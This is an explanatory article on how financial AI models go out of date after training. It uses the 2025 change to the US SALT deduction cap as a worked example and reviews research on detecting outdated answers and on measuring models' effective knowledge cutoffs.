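# Generative AI in Finance When Markets, Rules and Data Change After Training

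## What goes out of date in a financial AI model

Generative AI models are trained on very large collections of examples to produce text, numbers or other data. Banks, asset managers, tax preparers and private individuals use them for tasks such as answering tax questions, summarising company reports and forecasting prices. Tax limits, interest rates, company earnings and market behaviour keep changing after training ends, so a model can give an answer that was correct when its training data appeared but is wrong when someone relies on it.

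One example is a US tax rule called the SALT cap. People who pay federal income tax may subtract from their income either a flat amount (the standard deduction) or the sum of certain expenses (itemising). Those expenses include state and local taxes (SALT), but Congress caps how much of them a household may count. Congress set the cap at $10,000 starting in 2018, and in July 2025 raised it to $40,000 for most taxpayers, starting with tax year 2025.

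### How a language model comes to hold a fact

A language model is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. At each position in the text, the network uses the preceding tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually followed more probable. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), where wᵢ is the token at position i.

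Suppose the training text includes thousands of sentences that begin with some version of "the deduction for state and local taxes may not exceed" and continue with "$10,000". Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average prediction error, so by the end they make "$10,000" probable after such a beginning. The weights contain the fact only in this sense, with no dated entry for the SALT cap that somebody could look up and correct. The weights that produce the figure also help produce many other outputs. A model's stored knowledge is what it can answer from its weights alone. Developers normally hold the weights fixed once a model is in service, so an act of Congress does not change the model's stored knowledge.

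Developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date they give as the end of the training data, but it is only a rough guide to what a model knows. By July 2025, people had been writing about the $10,000 cap for more than seven years, while a model with a September 2025 cutoff would have only about two months of text with the new figure. The effective cutoff, the date after which tests show that a model's knowledge of a given kind of fact drops, may therefore be earlier than the published one. The probability a model gives "$10,000" also reflects how well the figure fits the training text as a whole, which is one reason a confident answer can be outdated.

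A model can answer from retrieved documents as well as from stored knowledge. In retrieval, a chatbot with a search tool or a bank's in-house assistant finds a document when the question arrives and adds its text to the model's input. The weights stay the same, but the output probabilities now depend on the document as well as the question. For example, the IRS, the federal tax agency, publishes *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 1040)*, which covers the form for itemising deductions. With the 2025 edition in the input, "$40,000" becomes a likely answer even for a model trained entirely on older text.

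Documents also go out of date. In CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?*, Caroline Bruckner, a tax professor at American University, pointed out that the IRS website has to carry information that was true for 2020 as well as information that is true for 2025, and that a general question about deductions may return some that no longer apply. Official text can also be wrong when it is published. The IRS's *Correction to state and local income tax deduction amount* replaces a passage on the cap in the agency's 2026 form for estimated tax payments, and says the agency will not revise the form. Anyone who gives a model the form without the correction is therefore supplying a passage that the IRS has withdrawn.

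### The two families of model and their uses

*Leveraging Large Language Models in Finance*, by Bagattini, Brière and colleagues, describes the uses of language models that came up at a June 2024 workshop of finance and technology experts. Firms were using or testing the models to find the relevant clauses in regulatory documents, draft reports, summarise calls and meetings, handle customer enquiries, extract figures from bank statements and tax forms, and read news or company filings for signals to buy or sell. These tasks depend on the models' stored knowledge to very different degrees. A model that summarises a contract has the contract in its input, so its training cutoff matters little, but a chatbot that answers a client's question about tax deductions without searching relies entirely on stored knowledge.

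Models trained on price series take in numbers such as past prices, returns and trading volumes, and sometimes interest rates or company accounts. They may output a forecast of tomorrow's return, an estimate of how widely prices will swing, a set of portfolio weights, or artificial price histories for testing a strategy. Investment firms use them for trading and allocation, and risk departments use them to estimate possible losses. The model's weights hold a relation between recent data and what tended to come next, rather than a sentence like "the cap is $10,000", and that relation can go out of date. These models overlap with language models in practice, since a language model that turns filings into buy and sell signals also depends on how prices respond to news.

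### Four things that change after training

Rules such as tax rates, contribution limits and accounting standards change on stated dates, and the new versions are published. Because a statute can set amounts years ahead, a model whose training data include the 2025 act could in principle give the right cap on the state and local tax (SALT) deduction for 2029. Rules can also change retroactively. The 2025 act became law on July 4, 2025, but governs the whole of tax year 2025. State law can lag further. According to Virginia Tax, the state's revenue department, Virginia's legislature adopted the federal cap amounts in 2026 for returns covering 2025, so a correct answer about a 2025 Virginia return changed after the year had ended.

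Facts such as the central bank's policy rate, a company's latest earnings or the name of its chief executive have no such timetable. Some stay true for years, while a share price may change in less than a second. No training set can contain next quarter's earnings, so a model without fresh data can do no better than repeat the last value in its training data or decline to answer.

Changes in market behaviour are harder to detect because no authority announces them. A market regime is a period in which returns, volatility and correlations behave in a broadly stable way. A model fitted to years when bonds tended to gain as shares fell will keep treating bonds as protection after that relationship ends. Analysts have to estimate the current relationship from noisy data, and they may need months of data to tell a new regime from a temporary run of poor results.

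The model itself can change even when markets and rules do not. Many firms rent a model from a provider that keeps its code and training data private, and the provider may put a newer version behind the same service or retire the old one. The new model's training data runs to a later date, which may well correct an outdated answer about the SALT cap. The change may also alter answers that used to be right, or the output format that the firm's other software expects. The firm ran its earlier tests on the old model, so the results may not hold for the new one.

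### The cap as a function of time

Let v(t) be the value of a fact on day t, c the training cutoff and q the day of the question. If the model has learned the fact correctly, its stored answer is v(c), which is outdated when v(c) ≠ v(q). This is enough for a policy rate, but a tax rule needs a second date, because people ask about a particular tax year under the law as it stands on a particular day. So let v(s, t) be the cap for tax year s under the law in force on day t.

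Cilluffo, Buffie and colleagues (2025) describe the old and new laws in *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law*, a report for Congress's research service. The 2017 tax act imposed the $10,000 cap only through tax year 2025. Section 70120 of the 2025 act raised the cap to $40,000 for 2025, with 1% increases each year through 2029 and a return to $10,000 from 2030. IRS pages confirm the amounts of $40,000 for 2025 and $40,400 for 2026. The broker Charles Schwab lists the amounts for later years and notes that there was generally no dollar cap before 2018. All of these amounts are halved for a married person who files separately.

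| Tax year | Cap under the law of March 2025 | Cap under the law since July 4, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | none | none |
| 2018–2024 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 2025 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| 2026 | none | $40,400 |
| 2027 | none | $40,804 |
| 2028 | none | $41,212 |
| 2029 | none | $41,624 |
| 2030 onward | none | $10,000 |

A model with a training cutoff in March 2025 may answer that the cap on the federal deduction for state and local taxes is $10,000 for tax year 2025, which was the law at the time but is now outdated. For 2026, it may answer that there is no cap, because the limit was then due to expire after 2025. That answer was also correct in March 2025, but it looks like a fabrication to a reader who knows only the present law. The model should still answer correctly for 2024. If Congress leaves the current schedule alone, a model that still answers $10,000 will be correct again for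 2030.

An answer is invented if there is no day t on which the law gave that value for any year s. Suppose a model gives the cap as $30,000. That answer is invented because no federal law has set that amount, but the number does appear in real documents. The Multistate Tax Commission's *Sec 112018 SALT Deduction* (2025) reproduces bill text from May 2025 with a $30,000 cap, which Congress did not enact. A model trained on text from that spring could have picked up the number from the bill or from news about it, and a user who later searches for the number will find pages that seem to confirm it. Finding a source for a figure is therefore a weaker check than finding the law in force.

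Income matters as well as time. For 2025 the cap shrinks by 30% of any income above $500,000 but never below $10,000. With m for modified adjusted gross income (roughly, income before the standard or itemised deduction), the IRS worksheet amounts to

cap = max($10,000, $40,000 − 0.30 × max(0, m − $500,000)).

The cap is $25,000 at an income of $550,000 and returns to $10,000 at $600,000, so the outdated figure still gives the right deduction for everyone above that level.

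### What a wrong cap costs one household

A married couple, both under 65, file a joint return for 2025. Their income is $350,000, so the reduction for high earners does not apply. They paid $36,000 in state and local taxes, $9,000 in deductible mortgage interest and $3,000 in deductible gifts to charity. Under the law in force they can deduct the whole $36,000, for an itemised total of $48,000. This is more than the $31,500 standard deduction for a couple, so they itemise.

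A model trained on the old law would count $10,000 of the taxes and reach an itemised total of $22,000. Because this is less than the pre-act standard deduction, which Cilluffo and colleagues give as $30,000, the model would advise the couple not to itemise.

| Cap in the answer | State and local taxes counted | Itemised total | Deduction the couple would take | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 (correct for 2025) | $36,000 | $48,000 | $48,000 | $0 |
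| $10,000 (outdated) | $10,000 | $22,000 | $30,000 (standard) | $18,000 |
| $30,000 (invented) | $30,000 | $42,000 | $42,000 | $6,000 |

The outdated cap understates one line by $26,000, but the standard deduction makes up part of the loss, so the total falls short by $18,000. If the couple's top tax rate is 24%, they would pay $4,320 too much. If the model, or the tax software around it, had used the current standard deduction with the old cap, the shortfall would be $16,500 and the extra tax $3,960. The invented cap would cost them $1,440, a third of the $4,320 caused by the outdated answer.

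Suppose the same couple asks about an amended return for 2024 and the model answers $40,000. That figure is current, but it is the cap for 2025, not 2024. If their tax bill was the same in 2024, they would enter $36,000 on a line where the law allows $10,000. That overstates the deduction by $26,000, and if they itemised on that basis they could owe the IRS money. Using the 2025 cap for 2026 is a much smaller error. The caps differ by $400, which has no effect on a couple whose taxes come to $36,000.

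### Covariate shift and concept drift

Statisticians describe these changes in terms that apply to both families of model. Let x be the input a model receives and y the right output. P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y|x) describes which output is right for a given input. A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data in use. In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. In concept drift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input now has a different right output.

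In the tax example, covariate shift could come from a firm's own growth. The firm might test a chatbot on customers who each pay less than $10,000 in state and local taxes. The cap doesn't affect these customers, so a chatbot that ignored it would pass. If the firm then opens the service to customers in high-tax states, the law stays the same, but the inputs move into a range where ignoring the cap produces wrong answers.

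The 2025 act caused concept drift. With $36,000 in taxes, the couple could deduct $10,000 on that line under the old law and $36,000 under the new one. The drift is only partial, because households that paid $10,000 or less in these taxes, and those with incomes of $600,000 or more, have the same deduction for 2025 under either version. A test consisting mostly of such households would show little or no loss of accuracy.

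Whether a change counts as concept drift depends partly on what the input x includes. If x includes the tax year and the date of the applicable law, the right answer for a given x never changes. The problem is then covariate shift, because people ask about combinations of dates that the training data did not cover. Much of the concept drift in tax answers therefore comes from questions that omit these dates, such as "What is the SALT cap?"

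For a model trained on price series, x might be the last sixty daily returns and y the next one. If volatility jumps and daily moves become larger than any in the training years, P(x) has changed, and a risk team can see this immediately in the inputs. If a run of falls used to precede a rebound but now precedes further falls, P(y|x) has changed, which the team can't detect from the inputs alone. Adding the missing variable would help, as it does in tax, but here that variable is the market regime, which has no published start and end dates.

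## How outdated answers differ from invented ones inside a language model

An outdated answer, such as $10,000 for the 2025 SALT cap, reads just as well as an invented one, such as $30,000. But if the network computes the two differently, software that reads its internal state might flag the outdated one. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked for such a difference in six publicly downloadable models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

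### Five classes of answer

The researchers took 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database, about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. Each fact lists the successive holders and the dates on which they started and finished. They wrote 3,511 questions about particular years from 2010 to 2026. A question counts as changed for a given model if the correct holder for that year took over after the model's cutoff. The researchers compared each answer with the full list of holders. The examples and counts below come from Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with a September 2022 cutoff.

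| Class of answer | Changed since the cutoff? | Example (right answer in brackets) | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | no | Bank of England, 2014: Carney (Carney) | 279 |
| Holder from the wrong period | no | Owner of Dynabook, 2020: Toshiba (Sharp) | 130 |
| Holder who left before the cutoff | yes | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026: Tuchel (Luis Enrique) | 190 |
| Holder at the cutoff | yes | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024: Wolf (Shapiro) | 165 |
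| Invented: no holder on the list | yes | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026: Bilić (Jelavić) | 864 |

Wolf and Tuchel are both outdated answers, but Wolf was still governor when Llama-2's training data ended. Tuchel had already left Paris by then, so the data probably included text about his successors, yet the model still gave his name. The study's figures on confidence in outdated answers cover only cases like Tuchel's.

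The table leaves out 1,611 other wrong answers about unchanged facts and 272 answers that the researchers set aside. By these counts, Llama-2 answered about 14% of the unchanged questions correctly, and the best of the six models, Google's Gemma-2-9B, about 24%. When a fact had changed, each of the six models invented a name more often than it gave a former holder. Together they produced 2,139 invented answers and 850 outdated ones.

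### What a linear probe can read

For every token it processes, each layer of a language model passes on a list of numbers called activations, typically a few thousand of them. A linear probe is a small classifier that turns this list into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of coefficients of the same length, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples without changing the model's own weights. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations point along it. If the probe works on new facts, the activations contain information about the label, but the model may not use it when it answers.

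Elbadry and colleagues read the activations at the first word of each answer, trained a probe to separate changed facts from unchanged ones, and tested it on facts left out of its training. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen changed fact a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

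The probes first reached an AUROC of 0.94 or more, partly because the prompt includes the year, and a question about 2026 is more likely to concern a changed fact than one about 2012. To reduce this effect, the researchers kept only questions about years after each model's cutoff, and AUROC fell to between 0.83 (Gemma-2-9B) and 0.95 (Llama-2). The year may still help somewhat, since more offices will have changed hands by 2026 than by 2024.

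Another probe, trained to separate holders who left before the cutoff from invented names, did even better, with AUROCs from 0.89 to 0.99. So the activations differ between many outdated and invented answers, but it is less clear what the difference represents. The probe could be picking up how familiar the subject is, because models may recall former holders of well-known offices and invent names for obscure ones. The samples are also small, with only 18 answers of the Tuchel kind from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B.

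### Why confidence gives little warning

The usual way to detect unreliable answers is to measure the model's uncertainty. Entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Semantic entropy applies the same idea to whole answers by asking the question several times, grouping the answers by meaning, and measuring how widely they scatter. Other methods train a probe on examples of right and wrong answers.

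None of these methods separated changed facts from unchanged ones well. Averaged across the six models, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.53 and semantic entropy 0.54, and all the methods fell between 0.49 and 0.57. SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on right and wrong answers, scored 0.53. When the researchers trained a similar network on changed and unchanged facts instead, it reached 0.82, so this kind of classifier could detect the difference when trained with the right labels.

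In the same study, the models were on average less sure of outdated answers than of correct ones. Mean entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for outdated ones and 2.93 for invented ones. This is compatible with the near-chance AUROCs, which compare all changed facts with all unchanged facts, whatever the model answered. Most answers about unchanged facts were wrong too, and probably uncertain, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart.

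Even a perfect error detector would have scored poorly on this test. Suppose the detector always identifies whether an answer is right, and the model gets a share a of the unchanged questions right and all the changed ones wrong. The detector ranks a changed fact above an unchanged one whenever the unchanged answer is right, but when both answers are wrong, its ranking is no better than chance. Its AUROC is therefore a + (1 − a)/2. The models in the study had overall accuracies of 8% to 24% on unchanged facts, which gives an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.62. For a model that got 90% of unchanged questions right, the same detector would reach 0.95. The 0.49 to 0.57 range is thus weak evidence that methods based on correctness must fail on outdated facts.

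A user would rather know whether entropy separates outdated answers from correct ones. There the study found that 31% of outdated answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer. If entropy in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, this would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64, which is better than chance but not by much. With a warning threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy, 55% of outdated answers passed without a warning, from 37% for Llama-3.1-8B to 72% for Qwen. A lower threshold would catch more of them and also flag more correct answers. (The paper's appendix claims that lower thresholds miss more, which cannot be right for a check that flags high entropy.)

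### Identical prompts, different cutoffs

Elbadry and colleagues tested whether the probe detects a property of the model or of the question. They gave pairs of models identical prompts about facts that had changed between the two models' training cutoffs. For example, Josh Shapiro became governor of Pennsylvania in January 2023, after Llama-2's cutoff but before Mistral-7B's, so the 2024 governor is a changed fact for Llama-2 and an unchanged one for Mistral-7B.

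On 618 prompts of this kind, Llama-2's probe score exceeded Mistral's with probability 0.998. Across twelve pairs of models, this probability ranged from 0.975 to 0.998. The wording, the year and the fame of the subject were the same for both models, so none of these can explain the gap by itself.

But the test varies the probe as well as the model, because each model had its own probe, trained on labels that the researchers derived from that model's cutoff. A more basic puzzle is what the probe could be detecting, since weights fixed in September 2022 cannot record a dismissal or takeover that nobody had yet announced.

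A probe may be detecting how changeable a fact is. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) describes a system that predicts how long an answer will stay true. One version sets the confidence to zero once the time since training exceeds that prediction. If football coaches tend to last two years, a coach's name from four years ago is probably wrong, and this can be inferred without any record of the dismissal. A probe could learn something similar, since the main test mixes jobs with high turnover and companies that rarely change owner.

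This explanation also predicts the cross-cutoff result, because more time has passed since the earlier cutoff. To separate the two readings, researchers would need to test whether the earlier model's score stays low on facts that did not change between the cutoffs. The published comparison uses only facts that changed. It also relies on a single cutoff date per model, whereas *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that models often have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training.

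The researchers also computed a direction from the average difference between outdated and correct answers about heads of government, and removed it from the models' activations. This direction is related to the probe's but not identical. Removing it changed none of 300 Llama-2 answers and fewer than 10% in the three other models. Adding a large amount of it lowered the outdated name's score, while the current holder's score stayed level or rose. Scores shifted in a similar way on correct and invented answers, and the researchers concluded that the direction reflects competition between possible holders rather than outdatedness as such. That would also fit the changeability reading, since a job with high turnover has many former holders as possible answers.

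### Is the failure structural?

Elbadry and colleagues argue that methods based on confidence or correctness cannot, "by construction", detect changed facts. Their reason is that the changed-fact direction is almost at right angles to the directions they found by training separate probes for correctness and uncertainty, with cosines of at most 0.14 (a right angle has a cosine of 0). When they removed those two directions from the activations and retrained the changed-fact probe, its AUROC changed by no more than 0.001.

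The retraining result shows that the activations contain information about changed facts that those two directions don't capture. Saying that the two directions are blind to changed facts is a stronger claim, and some of the paper's own numbers count against it. The small cosines prove little, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. When the researchers compared average activations without training a probe, the changed-fact and uncertainty directions overlapped, with cosines from 0.09 to 0.60. They attribute the overlap to other features, such as unfamiliar names, that shift both averages. In Mistral, the correctness probe's score also separated changed from unchanged facts at 0.71.

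Better support for a structural problem comes from work that did not concern dates. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject of the question. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer and measured how much the output probabilities changed. The error "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" comes from a strong learned association, because the two names often occur together. A wrong birthplace for someone who rarely appears in the training data is closer to a guess.

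In Llama-3-8B, the probability of the answer separated wrong guesses that didn't come from learned associations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86. For errors that did come from learned associations, the AUROC was 0.49, which is about chance, and the best probe of internal activations reached 0.69. The method used to sort the errors tends to put those that resemble correct recall in the second group, but other interventions on the activations showed the same resemblance. The outdated answer "$10,000" to a question about the SALT cap is also a strong learned association. If these results carry over to outdated answers, the model's confidence should be least useful for detecting the outdated figures that people once wrote about most.

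Confidence methods also have trouble detecting ordinary errors. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detection methods and found that many of the high scores in earlier work came from test sets that included the answer text in the prompt. On free answers that models had written from retrieved documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Two probes trained on labelled errors reached about 0.91 on another test set. The main model in that comparison had 70 billion weights, so the weakness isn't confined to small models. These results also mean that low scores on changed facts may be partly due to the detectors.

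Some of the overconfidence comes from how developers train models to follow instructions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated than their base models, meaning their stated confidence matched their accuracy less well. All six models in the changed-fact study were instruction-tuned, so different training might help. Larger models might help too. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that larger models and more reasoning effort generally improved calibration. However, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that all five frontier models were overconfident on questions from prediction markets, and that longer reasoning made them worse.

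Even a model that was perfectly calibrated when its training data ended could become overconfident with each later change in the law. To correct for this, it would need today's date and a rough estimate of how often each kind of fact changes.

Nobody appears to have repeated the probe experiment on financial facts or on a large commercial model, and Elbadry and colleagues leave open whether the result would hold at that scale. The nearest evidence from larger systems comes from *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025), which tested twelve models, six of them closed, on changes to Amazon and Microsoft cloud services and on disease outbreaks. It judged each model against the facts at that model's own training cutoff, so every change had happened before training ended. In 32% to 45% of cases, the models gave an outdated answer to an open question but chose the current one from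 a list.

Many of these models therefore seem to have stored the newer fact but produced the older one, as Llama-2 may have done with Tuchel. Guessing could explain part of the gap, since limits on cloud services tend to rise and the largest number on a list is often the newest. Still, a model trained a few months after the 2025 tax act might similarly pick $40,000 from a list but write $10,000 when asked without one. The closest work on professional rules is in medicine, where Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, in *Facts Fade Fast*, built two sets of questions to test for outdated knowledge.

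### Deciding when to search

A changed-fact probe could trigger a search only when the stored answer looks out of date. Elbadry and colleagues claim that this is about as accurate as searching whenever the model is uncertain, and costs less, but the first version of their paper reports no experiment to support the claim.

The probe's mean AUROC of 0.89 allows a rough estimate of how many false alarms it would raise. If its scores for changed and unchanged facts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of changed facts would also flag about 19% of unchanged ones. If 50 of 1,000 customer questions concern changed facts, the probe would catch 40 of them and raise about 180 false alarms. That would be tiresome for a human reviewer, but it may be acceptable if each alarm only triggers a search. However, a bank that rents a model through a provider's interface usually cannot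 read the activations, so it couldn't run the probe.

It may be simpler to judge whether a question's answer can change. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, asked twelve models whether the answer to a question stays the same over time. The best of them, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama-3.1, scored 0.875 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, against 0.637 for random guessing. A small classifier that the researchers trained for the task reached 0.906. Confidence was a poor substitute here too, since a model's uncertainty correlated only 0.17 to 0.35 with whether the answer can change. A firm could use such a classifier with a rented model and send every question about a tax limit to a search, without needing to know whether the limit has changed.

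Checking the answer against a document also seems to detect errors better than checking the model's confidence. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), semantic entropy detected Llama-3.1-8B's errors about scientists at an AUROC of 0.53, while a checker with the scientists' full profiles reached 0.81. This helps with outdated answers only if the document is up to date.

### Why people miss outdated answers

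Human reviewers face a similar difficulty, although the evidence is indirect because these experiments tested software, not people. A quick search often exposes an invented figure, but an outdated one passes because years of real pages agree with it. The outdated figure may also match what the reviewer learned when the old rule was in force. Asking the model again doesn't help much if it gives the same figure each time, and a second model of similar age may well give it too.

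Tests for language models have the same problem. Pletenev and colleagues list outdated reference answers in widely used question sets. A marker who follows the key would reward the old answer and penalise the new one. One set gives Beijing as the host of the next Winter Olympics. The researchers' updated answer for 2025 was Milan, which also went out of date when those Games took place in February 2026.

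## Where financial knowledge ends, measured with dated questions

A bank that rents a model usually cannot read its activations, but it can test the model with questions whose answers became public on known dates. The month after which accuracy falls is the model's effective cutoff for facts of that kind. The bank can then use search for questions about anything newer. Researchers who simulate trading on past data also need this date, because the model may have been trained on data showing what happened in earlier months.

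### Two ways to estimate an effective cutoff

In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues introduced the term "effective cutoff" and estimated it from text alone. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log P, which training lowers, so text close to the training data tends to have low perplexity. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

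Three of the models were trained on a dataset that included a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, and their perplexity was lowest on versions from around that month. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from 2019. Cheng and colleagues attribute such gaps between the date of the copy and the best-fitting version to new web crawls that contain a lot of old text, and to software that fails to remove near-duplicates. FalconRW's training data excluded wikipedia.org, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from about January 2020 because other websites had copied the pages.

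This method needs the probability of each token, which many commercial providers don't release, while testing with dated questions needs only the model's answers. *LLMLagBench* uses 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scores each answer from 0 to 2, and looks for dates when the average score changes abruptly. According to the study, OpenAI states a cutoff of July 2024 for its downloadable model gpt-oss-120b, but the model's scores dropped in September 2023. When the researchers asked the model for its own cutoff, it gave September 2021, so a model's answer to that question can't replace testing.

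Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored an average of 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The researchers suggest that successive phases of training could account for the two drops, but their results also show a drop in February 2023 for at least twelve other models, and the thirteen come from nine developers. The later questions may be harder, or the developers may have relied on the same web crawls. The score for events after December 2024 may also understate what Sonnet 4 knows, because the model declined 95% of those questions and a refusal earns no points even if the model has stored the fact.

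### Finding the month in which accuracy falls

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is a financial test that deals with both problems by forcing the model to choose an answer and comparing the model with older ones. It has 9,000 four-option questions, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Half are in Chinese about the Chinese market, and half are in English about the US market. They are split equally among four subjects: the economy and policy, industries and supply chains, market movements, and individual assets. One question asks for US inflation over the year to July 2024 (2.9%), and another asks which day in August 2024 the S&P 500 closed lowest (August 5). Each question is assigned to the month in which its answer became public, so the question about July's inflation is assigned to August.

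Software computed the answers to 130 of each month's questions from economic and market data. An OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote the other 70 from brokers' research reports. Three human experts reviewed a sample of 126 model-written questions, and at least two approved each one. Questions written by an OpenAI model might favour other OpenAI models, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol also become less accurate on the software-generated questions.

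The tested models answer each question three times, without documents or search. They must pick one of four options, so guessing alone gives 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 40% corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers, or fewer if the model can sometimes rule out an option.

To find out whether accuracy falls at all, the researchers start with the 13 months that end in the model's release month. They split this window at every possible point, leaving at least two months on each side, and check whether the earlier average exceeds both 25% and the later average. If the two averages differ by d, with n₁ questions before the split and n₂ after it, the p-value for the difference is

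p = exp(−2d² / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is cautious because it makes few assumptions about the scores. With six months before the split, seven after it, and a correction for trying ten split points, the test detects a decline only if accuracy falls by at least about 7 percentage points. If the test finds no decline, or the date proves unstable, the researchers add six earlier months and repeat the procedure with a stricter threshold.

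Once they have detected a decline, they fit a curve with a high level H, a straight fall and a low level L. Between the last month at the high level, S, and the first month at the low level, B, the fitted accuracy in month t is

L + (H − L) × (B − t)/(B − S).

They try every permitted pair of S and B and keep the pair with the smallest squared error, whose B is the measured boundary. For Claude Haiku 4.5, S is January 2025 and B is February 2025, because accuracy dropped from 37.0% to 27.2% between those two months. For GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy fell over seven months, from November 2025 to June 2026.

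To see how much the date depends on the choice of questions, the researchers resampled each month's questions 1,000 times, with replacement, and reran the whole procedure each time. GPT-6 Astra's boundary fell in the same month in 97.4% of the samples, but Sol's did in only 32.9%.

The researchers also gave the questions to four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which predate the months in this comparison. Between the first four and last four months of each window, the older models' accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points, while Sol's fell by 46.8 and Astra's by 50.2. Harder questions can therefore explain only a little of the fall for Sol and Astra. They could explain more of it for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose accuracy fell by 10.1 points, compared with 3.9 for the older models.

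### How old the knowledge was on release day

The table shows the number of calendar months from the measured boundary to the release month. The ranges cover the middle 90% of the dates that the resampling produced.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary (range) | Release date | Age of knowledge at release (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | June 2026 (June 2026) | September 3, 2026 | 3 months (3) |
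| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 16, 2026 | June 2026 (March–June 2026) | July 9, 2026 | 1 month (1–4) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 (July 2024–April 2025) | October 15, 2025 | 8 months (6–15) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | none found | April 2025 (February–July 2025) | February 16, 2026 | 10 months (7–12) |

The estimate that Sol's knowledge was one month old at release is probably too low. Sol's window ended in July 2026, and the procedure requires low accuracy to last at least two months, so June was the latest boundary it could return. More than half of the resamples put the boundary in April or earlier. Counted from S, when accuracy began to fall, Sol's knowledge was eight months old at release.

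Alibaba released Qwen3.5-397B while Americans were filing their 2025 tax returns. In tests by Li and colleagues, its knowledge of the economy and policy ends in April 2025, three months before Congress raised the cap on the state and local tax (SALT) deduction to $40,000. They did not ask about the cap, but without a search the model would probably still answer $10,000. Most of their questions are about new facts, such as a month's inflation figure, that have no earlier value to repeat. The test therefore shows when a model's knowledge ends, but not how many of its wrong answers are outdated and how many are invented.

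The boundary also depends on the subject. For Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026, it is March 2026 for the path of the market, June for industries and August for the economy and policy. The test detected no decline on individual assets. Each subject has only 50 questions a month, so in a 13-month window the test can only detect a fall in accuracy of about 14 points or more. If a model could answer few of the questions about individual assets to begin with, its accuracy may not be able to fall that far.

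Results also depend on language or market. Astra, Sol and Haiku 5.5 scored 7 to 10 points higher on the English questions about the US than on the Chinese questions about China. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, both from Chinese developers, have boundaries one month later on the Chinese questions than on the English ones. Language and market always change together in this test, so the test can't separate their effects.

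### Why the boundary can fall after the stated cutoff

Astra's measured boundary (B) is two months later than OpenAI's stated cutoff, and Sol's is four months later. Part of the gap arises because B marks the point where accuracy stops falling. Sol's accuracy started to drop after November 2025, about three months before its stated cutoff, and reached its low level four months after the cutoff.

Developers also attach different meanings to their dates. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of the training data. OpenAI gives April 30, 2026, as Astra's knowledge cutoff but reports in its training data summary that it collected some material as late as August. Astra could therefore have learned facts from May or June.

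Li and colleagues tested Sol and Astra through OpenAI's Codex service only in late October 2026, so the models behind those names may also have changed by then. If OpenAI had updated Sol since July, the measured boundary would be too late for the version it originally released. A bank could run dated questions regularly to detect such changes. The way the questions are dated can also make the measured boundary later, because some facts reach specialists before they appear in the reports the researchers used.

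The knowledge of gpt-oss-120b instead drops ten months before its stated cutoff, perhaps because the training data contained little text from the final months. Which date a firm should use depends on the task. A customer service tool that answers from stored knowledge should search when a question concerns events from S onward, since S is when answers begin to deteriorate. A researcher who wants a model with no knowledge of the test period should start that period after B, though the model may still know some individual facts from it.

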